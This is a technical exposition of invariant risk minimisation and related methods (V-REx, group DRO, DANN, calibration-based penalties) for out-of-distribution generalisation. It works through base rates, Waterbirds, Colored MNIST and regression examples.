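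Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, object that this definition of the environments excludes problems in which the label causes the features. They cite a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The disease damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere, but lighting, camera condition and the use of eye drops vary. They therefore assume that all causal relationships are the same in every environment and that only the distribution of an unobserved common cause changes, which alters how strongly lighting, for example, is associated with the disease.

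### When the label causes the features

Even this milder assumption does not make group membership redundant. Suppose that $z$ is a core feature that each label produces at the same rate in every group, so that $P(z \mid y, g) = P(z \mid y)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid z, g)}{P(y=0 \mid z, g)} = \frac{P(z \mid y=1)}{P(z \mid y=0)} \times \frac{P(y=1 \mid g)}{P(y=0 \mid g)}$$

The odds of the label given the feature and the group equal the likelihood ratio of the feature times the prior odds of the label in that group. The likelihood ratio is the same in every group, but the prior odds are the same only if the base rates are equal.

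In the Waterbirds training data, about 85% of the birds on water and 2% of the birds on land are waterbirds. Suppose a model detects a shape, such as a long neck, that is nine times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds on either background. The last row of the table uses the test data, where 642 of the 2,867 birds on each background are waterbirds.

| Images | Base rate of waterbirds | Prior odds | Odds given the shape | Probability of a waterbird given the shape |
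|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, water background | 0.85 | 5.67 | 51 | 0.98 |
| Training, land background | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Test, either background | 0.22 | 0.29 | 2.6 | 0.72 |

In the training data, a bird with the same shape is almost certainly a waterbird on water but unlikely to be one on land, where the probability is 0.13 using the unrounded base rate of 1.6%. The shape is a core feature by any ordinary standard, yet $P(y \mid z, g)$ differs greatly between the groups. Knowing the background as well as the shape would therefore make it much easier to guess the label.

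In the X-ray example, the smudge implied a 70% probability of pneumonia at both hospitals, although the base rates were 40% and 16%. By the same formula, this requires the smudge to have a likelihood ratio of 3.5 at hospital 1 and 12.25 at hospital 2. If pneumonia causes the smudge in the same way at both hospitals, there is no reason to expect such different ratios. The example is more natural if the smudge shows some earlier damage that makes pneumonia more likely.

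### Features that determine the label

Prior odds don't matter when the likelihood ratio is infinite or zero. In Waterbirds, this makes the label independent of the background once we know the species. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the species that count as waterbirds, including albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, and every other bird is a landbird, so the species determines the label.

A representation has to come very close to determining the label before the group becomes redundant. The training data has 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land, so for a photograph with a land background, the likelihood ratio in favor of a waterbird has to be about 6,180 for the probability of a waterbird to reach 0.99. The photograph may determine the label, but if a network sometimes confuses a cormorant with a crow, the background still adds information about the label to the network's learned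 $z$.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss how common such labels are in a dialogue between two fictional students. One student argues that most supervised learning predicts annotations people make after looking at the input. The input then causes the label, and developers often use several annotators to make the label nearly deterministic. If annotators everywhere follow the same rules, $P(y \mid x)$ is stable, and the other student concludes that ERM has a good chance of succeeding. But some labels do not come from the input, as in the dialogue's example of an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The X-ray does not fully determine the biopsy result, so the base rate of tumours at each hospital matters.

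### Equal base rates

The other way to satisfy the assumption is for every group to have the same base rate, even if the labels are not split evenly. In the Waterbirds test data, 22% of the birds are waterbirds on both backgrounds, so the shape implies the same 0.72 probability of a waterbird on each. An imperfect representation can therefore violate the invariance assumption in the training data and satisfy it in the test data, although the birds look the same in both.

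Theoretical work on IRM often assumes equal base rates. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a model in which the label generates both core and spurious features. The label's distribution and the way the core features depend on it are the same in every environment, so the core features satisfy the assumption. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) cites a related theorem for predictors that do not respond to changes in the spurious factors. If the base rates are equal, the best such predictor in any training environment is also the best in all the others.

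Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM under this condition on descriptions of film plots, which they treat as effects of the film's genre. Thrillers and romances were equally common in every environment. The researchers inserted a word that usually matched the genre in training and never matched it at test time. When a fifth of the training labels were flipped, ERM classified 15% of the test descriptions correctly and IRM classified 73% correctly. They caution that the result applies to IRM with stable label proportions, and that IRM could still fail if the proportions changed.

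Small differences in base rates do limited damage. Wang and Veitch show that if the representation has the same distribution given the label in every environment, a predictor's loss in a new environment is its training loss with each label's contribution multiplied by the label's new frequency divided by its old one. If the share of patients with a disease rises from 20% to 30%, the loss can rise by at most half. They think such limited shifts are common in practice. But in the Waterbirds training data, the odds that a bird is a waterbird, calculated from the exact counts, differ between the two backgrounds by a factor of nearly 360.

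### Why reweighting the labels can backfire

If unequal base rates are the problem, an obvious remedy to try is reweighting the training examples to equalise the groups' base rates. Wang and Veitch tested this on a version of the digit-and-colour task with four training groups, where one label's share was 90%, 10%, 70% and 30%. As before, the digit differs from the label 25% of the time in every group, and the colour's error rate varies by group.

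In the first experiment, the label causes the digit. IRMv1 failed to discard the colour. In a test group with equal numbers of each label, where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, its predictions would be right only 42.5% of the time. After reweighting, IRMv1 relied almost entirely on the digit, which is right 75% of the time.

In the second experiment the digit causes the label, and the base rates differ because some groups have more high digits than others. This time IRMv1 learned to predict from the digit without reweighting. When Wang and Veitch reweighted the labels, it learned to give even odds for every image, because reweighting made an invariant feature look spurious. Before reweighting, a high digit has the matching label with probability 0.75 in both of the two most unequal groups. Afterwards the probability is 0.88 in the group where high digits are rare and 0.56 in the group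 where they are common.

Whether to balance the labels therefore depends on the direction of causation, which may not be identifiable from the data. In the original task, with equal base rates everywhere, either direction can produce exactly the same data. Wang and Veitch add that people who use IRM often standardise the label proportions without documenting it, and so change the causal assumption without noticing. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, find that balancing in general does not, in many cases, remove the unwanted dependence from the causal graph, and that it can interfere with other remedies such as regularisation.

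The direction of causation also determines which kind of invariance a good representation should have. Wang and Veitch prove that, under their assumptions, a representation unaffected by the spurious factors satisfies separation when the label causes the features. It satisfies the invariance assumption when the features cause the label and the common cause affects the label only through the features. If the common cause instead affects the label directly, the representation has the same distribution in every environment, but there may be no stable rule for predicting the label from it.

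A single dataset can mix these structures. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, describe hospital data in which a disease causes symptoms, biomarkers share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond to both the disease and its unrecorded severity. They warn that if a feature causes the label, a method that enforces separation will discard the information that makes the feature useful.

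### Groups defined by the label

So far, "group" has meant something like a hospital or a background. Evaluations on Waterbirds instead use four groups, one for each pair of label and background. Evaluations on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or neutral, likewise combine the label with whether the comment mentions a demographic identity.

When the group determines the label, $P(y \mid z, g)$ is always 0 or 1. The invariance assumption then holds only if $P(y \mid z)$ is also always 0 or 1, meaning that $z$ alone determines the label. Equalizing base rates across groups cannot fix this, because each group contains only one label. Ignoring the group raises the lowest achievable log loss from $H(Y \mid Z, G) = 0$ to $H(Y \mid Z)$, which is all the uncertainty about the label that remains given $z$.

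A milder form of the problem arises when the groups depend on a consequence of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance that IRM needs. Of the patients with smudges, 70% have pneumonia. Suppose a developer divides these patients by whether they later received antibiotics. If 90% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others received antibiotics, then 95% of the treated patients and 21% of the untreated ones have pneumonia. The probability of pneumonia given a smudge therefore differs between these groups, though it was the same at both hospitals.

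### Selection into the dataset

The way examples enter a dataset can break the assumption even if it is true in the population. Let $S = 1$ mean that an example was selected. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds}(y \mid z, g, S=1) = \text{odds}(y \mid z, g) \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid y=1, z, g)}{P(S=1 \mid y=0, z, g)}$$

If selection depends only on the features and the group, the last factor is 1 and selection changes nothing. If it depends only on the label, the factor is the same for every group, so the group remains redundant, but the model's probabilities are wrong for the population.

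The damage is worse when selection depends on both the label and the group. In one of their simulations, Pfohl and colleagues select people without the label 80% of the time in both groups, and people with the label 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. Suppose people with some feature value have a 0.5 probability of having the label in both groups of the population. In the selected data, that probability is 0.38 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, so group membership is now informative, but only because of how the data were collected.

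Under covariate shift, if selection depends on the label and the features but not the group, the group still adds nothing in the selected data once we know the features, so those data don't reveal a problem. But the errors in the model's probabilities vary with the features, whose distribution differs by group. In the full population, the same score can therefore correspond to different label frequencies in different groups.

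*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen with clinical notes. Two sites supply notes for a model that detects mentions of substance abuse, and one of them has sought out notes that contain such mentions. The model can learn to recognise that site's notes, for example by a characteristic acronym, and raise its predictions for them. When the site switches to ordinary notes, the model overestimates substance abuse there. The label proportions depend on how the site chose its notes, so they could change without any change in the patients.

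### A weaker assumption that keeps the group

Cheng and colleagues propose an assumption that allows both unequal base rates and differences in presentation. They divide the input into group features $x_1$, such as age, and other features $x_2$, such as symptoms. They compare a source population, which has labels, with a target population, which does not, and assume that

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_2 \mid y, x_1) = P_{\text{source}}(x_2 \mid y, x_1)$$

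They call this group-label shift. A disease may affect children and adults differently, as long as its effect on each group is the same in both populations. The joint distribution of group and label can change. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) had earlier made the same kind of assumption and described it as an expanded form of label shift.

The assumption allows us to correct a prediction instead of discarding features. Within each group, only the prior odds have changed, so

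$$\text{odds}_{\text{target}}(y \mid x_2, g) = \text{odds}_{\text{source}}(y \mid x_2, g) \times \frac{\text{prior odds of } y \text{ in } g \text{, target}}{\text{prior odds of } y \text{ in } g \text{, source}}$$

In the Waterbirds example, this correction changes the training probabilities of 0.98 on water and 0.16 on land to 0.72 on both, which is right for the test data. It would also work if the shape were nine times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds on water, but only four times as common on land. The corrected probabilities would then be 0.72 on water and 0.54 on land, so the model would still need to know the background.

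The new base rates within each group are usually unknown, so both methods estimate the change from unlabelled target data. Sun and colleagues report that their method outperformed ERM and methods that aim for invariance on several image and text datasets and a collection of chest X-rays. Cheng and colleagues also found better accuracy on a task derived from Waterbirds, but their method requires the other features to carry information about the label within groups, and it assumes a specific mathematical form for how the mix of groups and labels changes.

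Group-label shift requires less of different groups than the invariance assumption does, but it does not cover a group that is absent from the source data. A new hospital, for example, has no earlier $P(x_2 \mid y, g)$ to carry over. Group-label shift also fails if the features change within a group, as when a familiar hospital replaces its scanner.

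## How invariant risk minimisation and related methods impose the condition

Even if some representation satisfies the invariance assumption, a developer still has to find it. Arjovsky and colleagues state the search as an optimisation problem. IRM looks for the representation $\phi$ and classifier $w$ with the lowest total training loss, subject to $w$ being optimal in every training environment:

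$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \phi) \text{ for every } e$$

The problem has two levels, because a candidate $\phi$ is acceptable only if $w$ solves a second optimisation problem in each environment. For a neural network, checking this exactly would mean training a classifier to completion in every environment each time $\phi$ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived IRMv1, an approximation that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss.

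### A regression with one stable coefficient

The earlier example in which $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise also has a third variable, $X_2$. In full, with $N(0, v)$ standing for random noise with mean 0 and variance $v$, it is

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

$X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ from a linear combination of the features. The best coefficients in each environment are as follows.

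| Features used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same coefficient in both, because that coefficient is the one in the equation that generates $Y$, and the amount of noise does not affect it. $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with an error of variance 1, so its coefficient depends on how uncertain $Y$ is without it, and therefore on $\sigma^2$. When the regression uses both features, the coefficient on $X_1$ varies too, because $X_1$ helps only to the extent that $X_2$ leaves $Y$ uncertain.

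With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM predicts $0.0625 X_1 + 0.9375 X_2$. Its squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for $X_1$ alone. But in a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ where $X_2$ is $-Y$ plus noise, the ERM predictor's error rises to 73.6, while the error from $X_1$ alone is still 10. Reweighting the training environments would not help, because every mixture of the two gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.909 and 0.952. The older method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen also fails here, because it selects features whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, and the errors from $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

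### From the constraint to IRMv1

To get from the two-level problem to IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraint with a penalty $D(w, \phi, e)$, which measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$:

$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_e \big[ R^e(w \circ \phi) + \lambda\, D(w, \phi, e) \big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

An obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment. For squared loss and linear classifiers, the best classifier has an explicit formula:

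$$w^e_\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X^e)\phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X^e) Y^e\big]$$

The distance between $w$ and the best classifier is a bad penalty because it can grow as the representation approaches invariance. In the regression, let $\phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ the representation keeps, and let $w = (1, 0)$, which uses only $X_1$. At $c = 0$ the representation is invariant and $w$ is optimal. For any other $c$, the best classifier undoes the scaling by multiplying the second feature by $1/c$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the squared distance is 1.7 at $c = 1$ and 83 at $c = 0.1$, and it goes to infinity as $c$ approaches 0. Gradient descent would therefore move $c$ away from 0, and so away from the invariant representation.

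The matrix inverse causes this problem. Without it, the condition for an optimal $w$ is $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top] w = \mathbb{E}[\phi Y]$, and the penalty can measure how badly $w$ violates that equation:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w, \phi, e) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(X^e)\phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X^e) Y^e] \big\|^2$$

In the example this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, a smooth curve with its minimum at $c = 0$.

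There is still a loophole. Dividing $\phi$ by 10 and multiplying $w$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides $D_{\text{lin}}$ by 100, so training could shrink the penalty without making the model any more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$ and training only $\phi$. This costs nothing, because $\phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. They prove that for linear models a single number is enough, so they let $\phi$ output the prediction itself and set $w = 1.0$. The penalty then becomes the squared gradient of the loss with respect to this dummy multiplier, which also makes sense for losses other than squared error:

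$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

This is IRMv1. The gradient is nonzero whenever multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in environment $e$. In classification the outputs are log-odds, so a larger multiplier means more confident predictions. In the digit-and-colour example, a model that relies on the colour will be underconfident in group A, where the colour is more reliable, and overconfident in group B, so the penalty is nonzero in both.

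For the regression we can find the unpenalised predictors by hand. The gradient for the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$2\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + 2b^2$$

The gradient has to be zero at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, so the expression in brackets must be zero, which gives $b = 0$ and then $a^2 = a$. The only predictors without a penalty are therefore $X_1$ and the constant 0, and $X_1$ has the lower loss. The ERM predictor has a gradient of 0.59 in one environment and −0.59 in the other, but its total loss is 1.9, compared with 30 for $X_1$. $X_1$ therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 41.

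Arjovsky and colleagues also ran larger versions of this regression, with ten-dimensional features. Some versions included hidden common causes or mixed the features together. IRMv1 recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM in all eight set-ups, usually by orders of magnitude.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) addresses the two-level problem without restricting $w$ to a linear function. It gives each group its own classifier $w^e$ and makes predictions with the average of these classifiers. The method updates the classifiers in turn, adjusting each one to lower its own group's loss. At an equilibrium, no change to a single classifier can lower its group's loss further. Since changing any one classifier enough can move the average anywhere, the average must be optimal for every group, which is the IRM constraint. The argument only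 requires the class of classifiers to be closed under addition and scaling.

They also prove that under certain conditions $\phi$ can return the input unchanged. But those conditions require $\phi$ to be invertible, so it cannot discard anything. Returning the input therefore works only if the whole input already satisfies the invariance condition, and not in a task such as digit-and-colour, where $\phi$ must discard a feature.

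### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 with a neural network on Colored MNIST, the image version of that task. They labelled greyscale digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green according to its final label, with the colour wrong as often as in the two-feature example. The two training environments correspond to groups A and B, and the test environment to the new group. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

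| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's training accuracy is higher than the 85% that the best rule based on digit and colour can reach, so the network must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. The greyscale network shows how well a model can do without colour, and IRMv1 came within about six points of it. IRMv1 did about four points worse in the test environment than in training, which suggests it still used colour a little. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the frequency of the label against the model's output, IRMv1's curves were closer together across environments than ERM's. They still differed at the most extreme outputs, where there were few images to learn from.

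### Equalising the losses

A model that relies on the colour also has unequal losses, because the colour is more reliable in one training group than in the other. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise this inequality directly. Their method V-REx adds the variance of the $m$ group losses to their sum:

$$\min_\phi \; \sum_{e=1}^m R^e(\phi) + \beta \operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(\phi), \dots, R^m(\phi)\big)$$

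If we use error rates as the losses, the colour rule's losses of 0.1 and 0.2 sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The digit rule's losses of 0.25 in each group sum to 0.5 and have a variance of 0, so the digit rule has the lower objective when $\beta$ is above 80.

The word "extrapolation" comes from a second version of the method, MM-REx, which minimises the largest weighted sum of the group losses. The weights must add up to 1 and be at least $\lambda_{\min}$. With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ this is group DRO, and the worst case is the worst group. The colour rule then wins, with a worst-case error of 20% against 25% for the digit rule. Negative weights represent groups more extreme than any in the training data. Counting the second group 8 times and subtracting the first 7 times gives a group where the colour is wrong $8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 90\%$ of the time, as in the Colored MNIST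 test environment. Any $\lambda_{\min}$ below −0.5 is enough for the digit rule to win.

However, an invariant predictor can have less equal losses across groups than one that is not invariant. In the three-variable regression, $X_1$ alone has losses of 10 and 20, while the ERM predictor has 0.92 and 0.96. ERM's losses are lower and more equal, so the V-REx objective is lower for the ERM predictor than for the invariant one at every value of $\beta$. Krueger and colleagues confirm that V-REx does badly, and IRM well, when the noise in the label varies between groups. They add that V-REx cannot distinguish noise from underfitting, and so may force a model to predict equally badly in every group.

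On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment with the settings Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRMv1. Krueger and colleagues then varied the mix of inputs as well, making the classes, digits or shades of colour unevenly common in the two training groups, and V-REx outperformed IRM in each case. But both methods were hard to tune. In a random search over 340 settings with strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials for class, digit and colour imbalance respectively.

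Krueger and colleagues also mark some of the Colored MNIST results in their comparison as tuned on the test set, which a developer facing an unknown group could not do. They also tested the methods on a version of the task in DomainBed, a benchmark suite, and chose the settings using only the training groups. V-REx scored 52.1%, ERM 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. DomainBed scores the task differently, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the table above, but the differences between methods have nearly disappeared. The penalties can therefore remove the colour, but a developer may not be able to tell from the training groups which setting does so.

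### A contest between two predictors

If group membership adds nothing to $z$, a predictor that also sees the group should do no better than one that does not. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, train both kinds of predictor and use the difference between them as a penalty. Their representation is a "rationale", a short selection of words from a text that should justify the label. A generator selects the words, and the two predictors, $f_i(z)$ and $f_e(z, g)$, each learn to predict the label from them as well as they can. The generator minimises

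$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of the group-blind predictor, $L_e$ is the loss of the group-aware one and $h$ is an increasing function. If both predictors are flexible enough to reach their lowest possible log loss, $L_i - L_e$ equals the conditional mutual information $I(Y; G \mid Z)$, the cost of ignoring the group. The method therefore targets the full condition, where IRM compares only average labels. But a weak group-aware predictor would miss differences between the groups and make the penalty too small.

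Chang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They split the training reviews into two groups and put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match its verdict 90% of the time in one group and 70% in the other. In the test groups the match rates were 10% and 30%. A standard method, which picks the most predictive words, included the planted punctuation in 78% of its test rationales and classified 72.3% of the reviews correctly. The contest method never selected the punctuation and classified 87.1% correctly. Chang and colleagues tuned both methods on reviews where the punctuation carried no information about the verdict, which gave the contest method some help.

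They also used beer reviews, where ratings for appearance, aroma and taste tend to rise and fall together. For 20-word rationales about appearance, the contest method had an F1 score of 53 out of 100, measured by overlap with the words human annotators had marked, while two earlier methods scored 12 and 14. All three had similar validation accuracy (78% to 83%), so accuracy alone would not have shown that two of them were selecting words from the wrong sentences.

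### Calibration in every group

IRMv1 checks one number per group, namely whether rescaling all the outputs would help. A more demanding test looks at each score separately. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = \alpha, G = g] = \alpha \quad \text{for every score } \alpha \text{ and every training group } g$$

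Calibration in every group is stricter than group sufficiency, so a score that meets it is also invariant, in the sense that the average label at a given score is the same across groups. Wald and colleagues also prove a converse, that any invariant score can be transformed so that it is calibrated in every group, without raising its squared error in any of them.

They turn this requirement into a penalty called CLOvE, which developers add to the ordinary loss. For a group with $n$ examples it is

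$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} (c_i - p_i)(c_j - p_j)\, k(p_i, p_j)$$

and the total penalty is the sum over groups. Here $p_i$ is the model's confidence in the label it chose for example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel $k$ is large when two confidences are close. If the model is overconfident at some level of confidence, $c_i - p_i$ is negative on average there, the products are positive on average, and the penalty grows. In the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, adding this penalty to the loss leads to the digit, which is not always so for IRMv1. It has a blind spot, however. Since $p_i$ refers to the chosen label, overconfidence about one label can cancel underconfidence about the other.

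On the WILDS task of detecting tumours at an unseen hospital, fine-tuning with CLOvE raised the accuracy of ERM networks from 66.7% to 75.8%. Wald and colleagues got about half of that gain without group labels, reaching 71.2% by recalibrating the finished networks on pooled data. A version of recalibration that minimised the worst group's error did no better. The original networks' accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs.

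Calibration may be more useful for choosing between trained models. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on Colored MNIST by three methods and measured each one's calibration error on held-out data from the training groups. This error had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test environment, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the link to data from a single source. Multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup in a family of overlapping subgroups, instead of only a few recorded ones. The paper proves that this guarantees invariance across a set of possible target populations if the family includes the density ratios between those targets and the source.

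### Matching the distribution of the features

Another family of methods requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group, $Z \perp G$. A domain-adversarial network (DANN) does this by training a second network to predict the group from $z$, while training $\phi$ to make those predictions fail. This resembles the contest of Chang and colleagues, except that their extra network predicts the label instead of the group. In the earlier X-ray example, training a DANN would push $\phi$ to discard the smudge because it helps predict the group.

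Developers mostly use DANN for domain adaptation, where they have labelled data from a source group and only unlabelled data from the target group. The usual justification is an inequality:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \text{distance between the distributions of } z + \lambda^*$$

The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest total error over both groups that any single classifier on top of $\phi$ could achieve. DANN reduces the first two terms and in effect treats $\lambda^*$ as a constant, although it depends on $\phi$.

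*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this fails completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that returns 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either group. Now let $\phi$ add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs. Both groups are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match perfectly, but the label is 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. For every classifier on this $z$, the source and target error rates add up to 1, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source gets every target example wrong.

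The base rates are equal in that example. When they differ, matching forces errors whatever $\phi$ does. Zhao and colleagues measure differences with the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Their proof for two-valued labels combines three facts:

- The model computes its predictions from $z$, so the predictions cannot differ more between the groups than $z$ does.
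- Within a group, the distance between the true and the predicted label distributions is at most the square root of the error rate $\varepsilon$.
- By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two groups' true label distributions is at most the sum of the other distances.

Together these give $d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) \le d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$, where $S$ is the source and $T$ the target. If the labels differ at least as much as the features, it follows that

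$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big( d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T) \big)^2$$

Better matching makes the second distance smaller and the lower bound larger. Suppose half of the source examples and 90% of the target examples have the label 1. With perfectly matched features, a model predicts 1 equally often in both groups. If it makes no mistakes on the source, it predicts 1 for half of the examples in each group, so it must be wrong on at least 40% of the target examples. The general bound guarantees an error of only about 7% here, so the actual error can be much larger than the bound. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that match features in this way "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ.

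Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images whose label distributions differ. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy on the source kept rising. The decline fits the theory, though ordinary overfitting to the source could also produce it.

Matching within each label, $Z \perp G \mid Y$, avoids the problem with base rates. But it requires labels, or guesses at them, in every group, and it fails under covariate shift. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a feature with finitely many values that determines the label apart from random flips, where only the frequencies of the values differ between groups. The whole input satisfies the invariance assumption, but for almost every pair of frequencies, matching within labels rules out every informative representation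 that satisfies the assumption.

### Newer penalties, and what happens as the penalty grows

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if a model's total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient that IRMv1 penalises in each training group is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. So a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no penalty, even if it relies on a spurious feature.

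Their remedy borrows the extrapolation of Krueger and colleagues. Negative weights make sense for losses because a loss is an average over the data, but the IRMv1 penalty is the square of an average. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the gradient for each example before averaging:

$$J_e(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, | \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \ell(w \cdot \phi(X^e), Y^e) |^2 \,\big]$$

One version of the method penalises the largest weighted sum of the $J_e$, with negative weights allowed, and the other penalises their sum plus their variance. In the reported experiments, on synthetic data and four image datasets, both had better accuracy and calibration than earlier forms of IRM. But $J_e$ is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty, and when labels are noisy it is positive even for the ideal invariant predictor, because single examples still have nonzero gradients. A model that predicts even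 odds for every example has $J_e = 0$, so training favours this useless model if $\lambda$ is too large.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study how existing penalties behave as their strength increases. They model the weight on a feature as a product $\beta = w\theta$, as in a small two-layer network, and expand the objective around zero weight. The outcome depends on whether the penalty contributes a term in $w^2$ or only fourth-order terms, such as $w^2\theta^2$. A $w^2$ term can make zero a stable equilibrium, so that the feature disappears at a finite penalty strength. A fourth-order term has almost no effect near zero, so it shrinks the weight without eliminating it.

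| Method | Predicted reliance on a spurious feature as the penalty grows |
|---|---|
| Matching average features | Disappears at a finite strength |
| V-REx | Shrinks steadily, but some remains |
| IRM | May rise and fall, with sharp drops at large strengths |
| Group DRO | Falls at first, then may level off above zero |
| DANN | May be unstable and differ between runs |

For a penalty of the $w^2$ kind, Wang and colleagues calculate the strength at which a feature disappears:

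$$\lambda_c = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}$$

$a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ measures how much it varies between environments, and $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. When $\mu = 0.1$, a spurious feature with $a = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.7$ disappears at an invariance penalty strength of 5, and a core feature with $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ disappears at 24. Any strength between 5 and 24 removes the spurious feature and keeps the core one, even though the spurious feature predicts the label better.

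Wang and colleagues found the predicted patterns in small linear and nonlinear networks, mostly on synthetic data. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties began to damage the core features at lower strengths, because random differences between samples made stable features look unstable. The calculation also assumes that the sensitivities $\gamma$ are known, but with several features, a finite number of training environments does not determine them without further assumptions about the data.

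## When a few training groups are enough to find the invariant features

Even if some representation satisfies the invariance assumption, IRM can find it only if every spurious feature's relation to the label changes visibly between the training groups. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting one dataset randomly in half doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution. The number of different groups a developer needs depends mostly on how many features vary between groups.

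### The count for linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear data. The label is a weighted sum of core variables plus noise independent of them. Other variables may be correlated with the noise, by an amount that varies between groups. The model's input is $d$ numbers that linearly mix all these variables, and a suitable matrix can recover the core ones from it. The representation is a matrix of rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ linearly independent combinations of the $d$ inputs.

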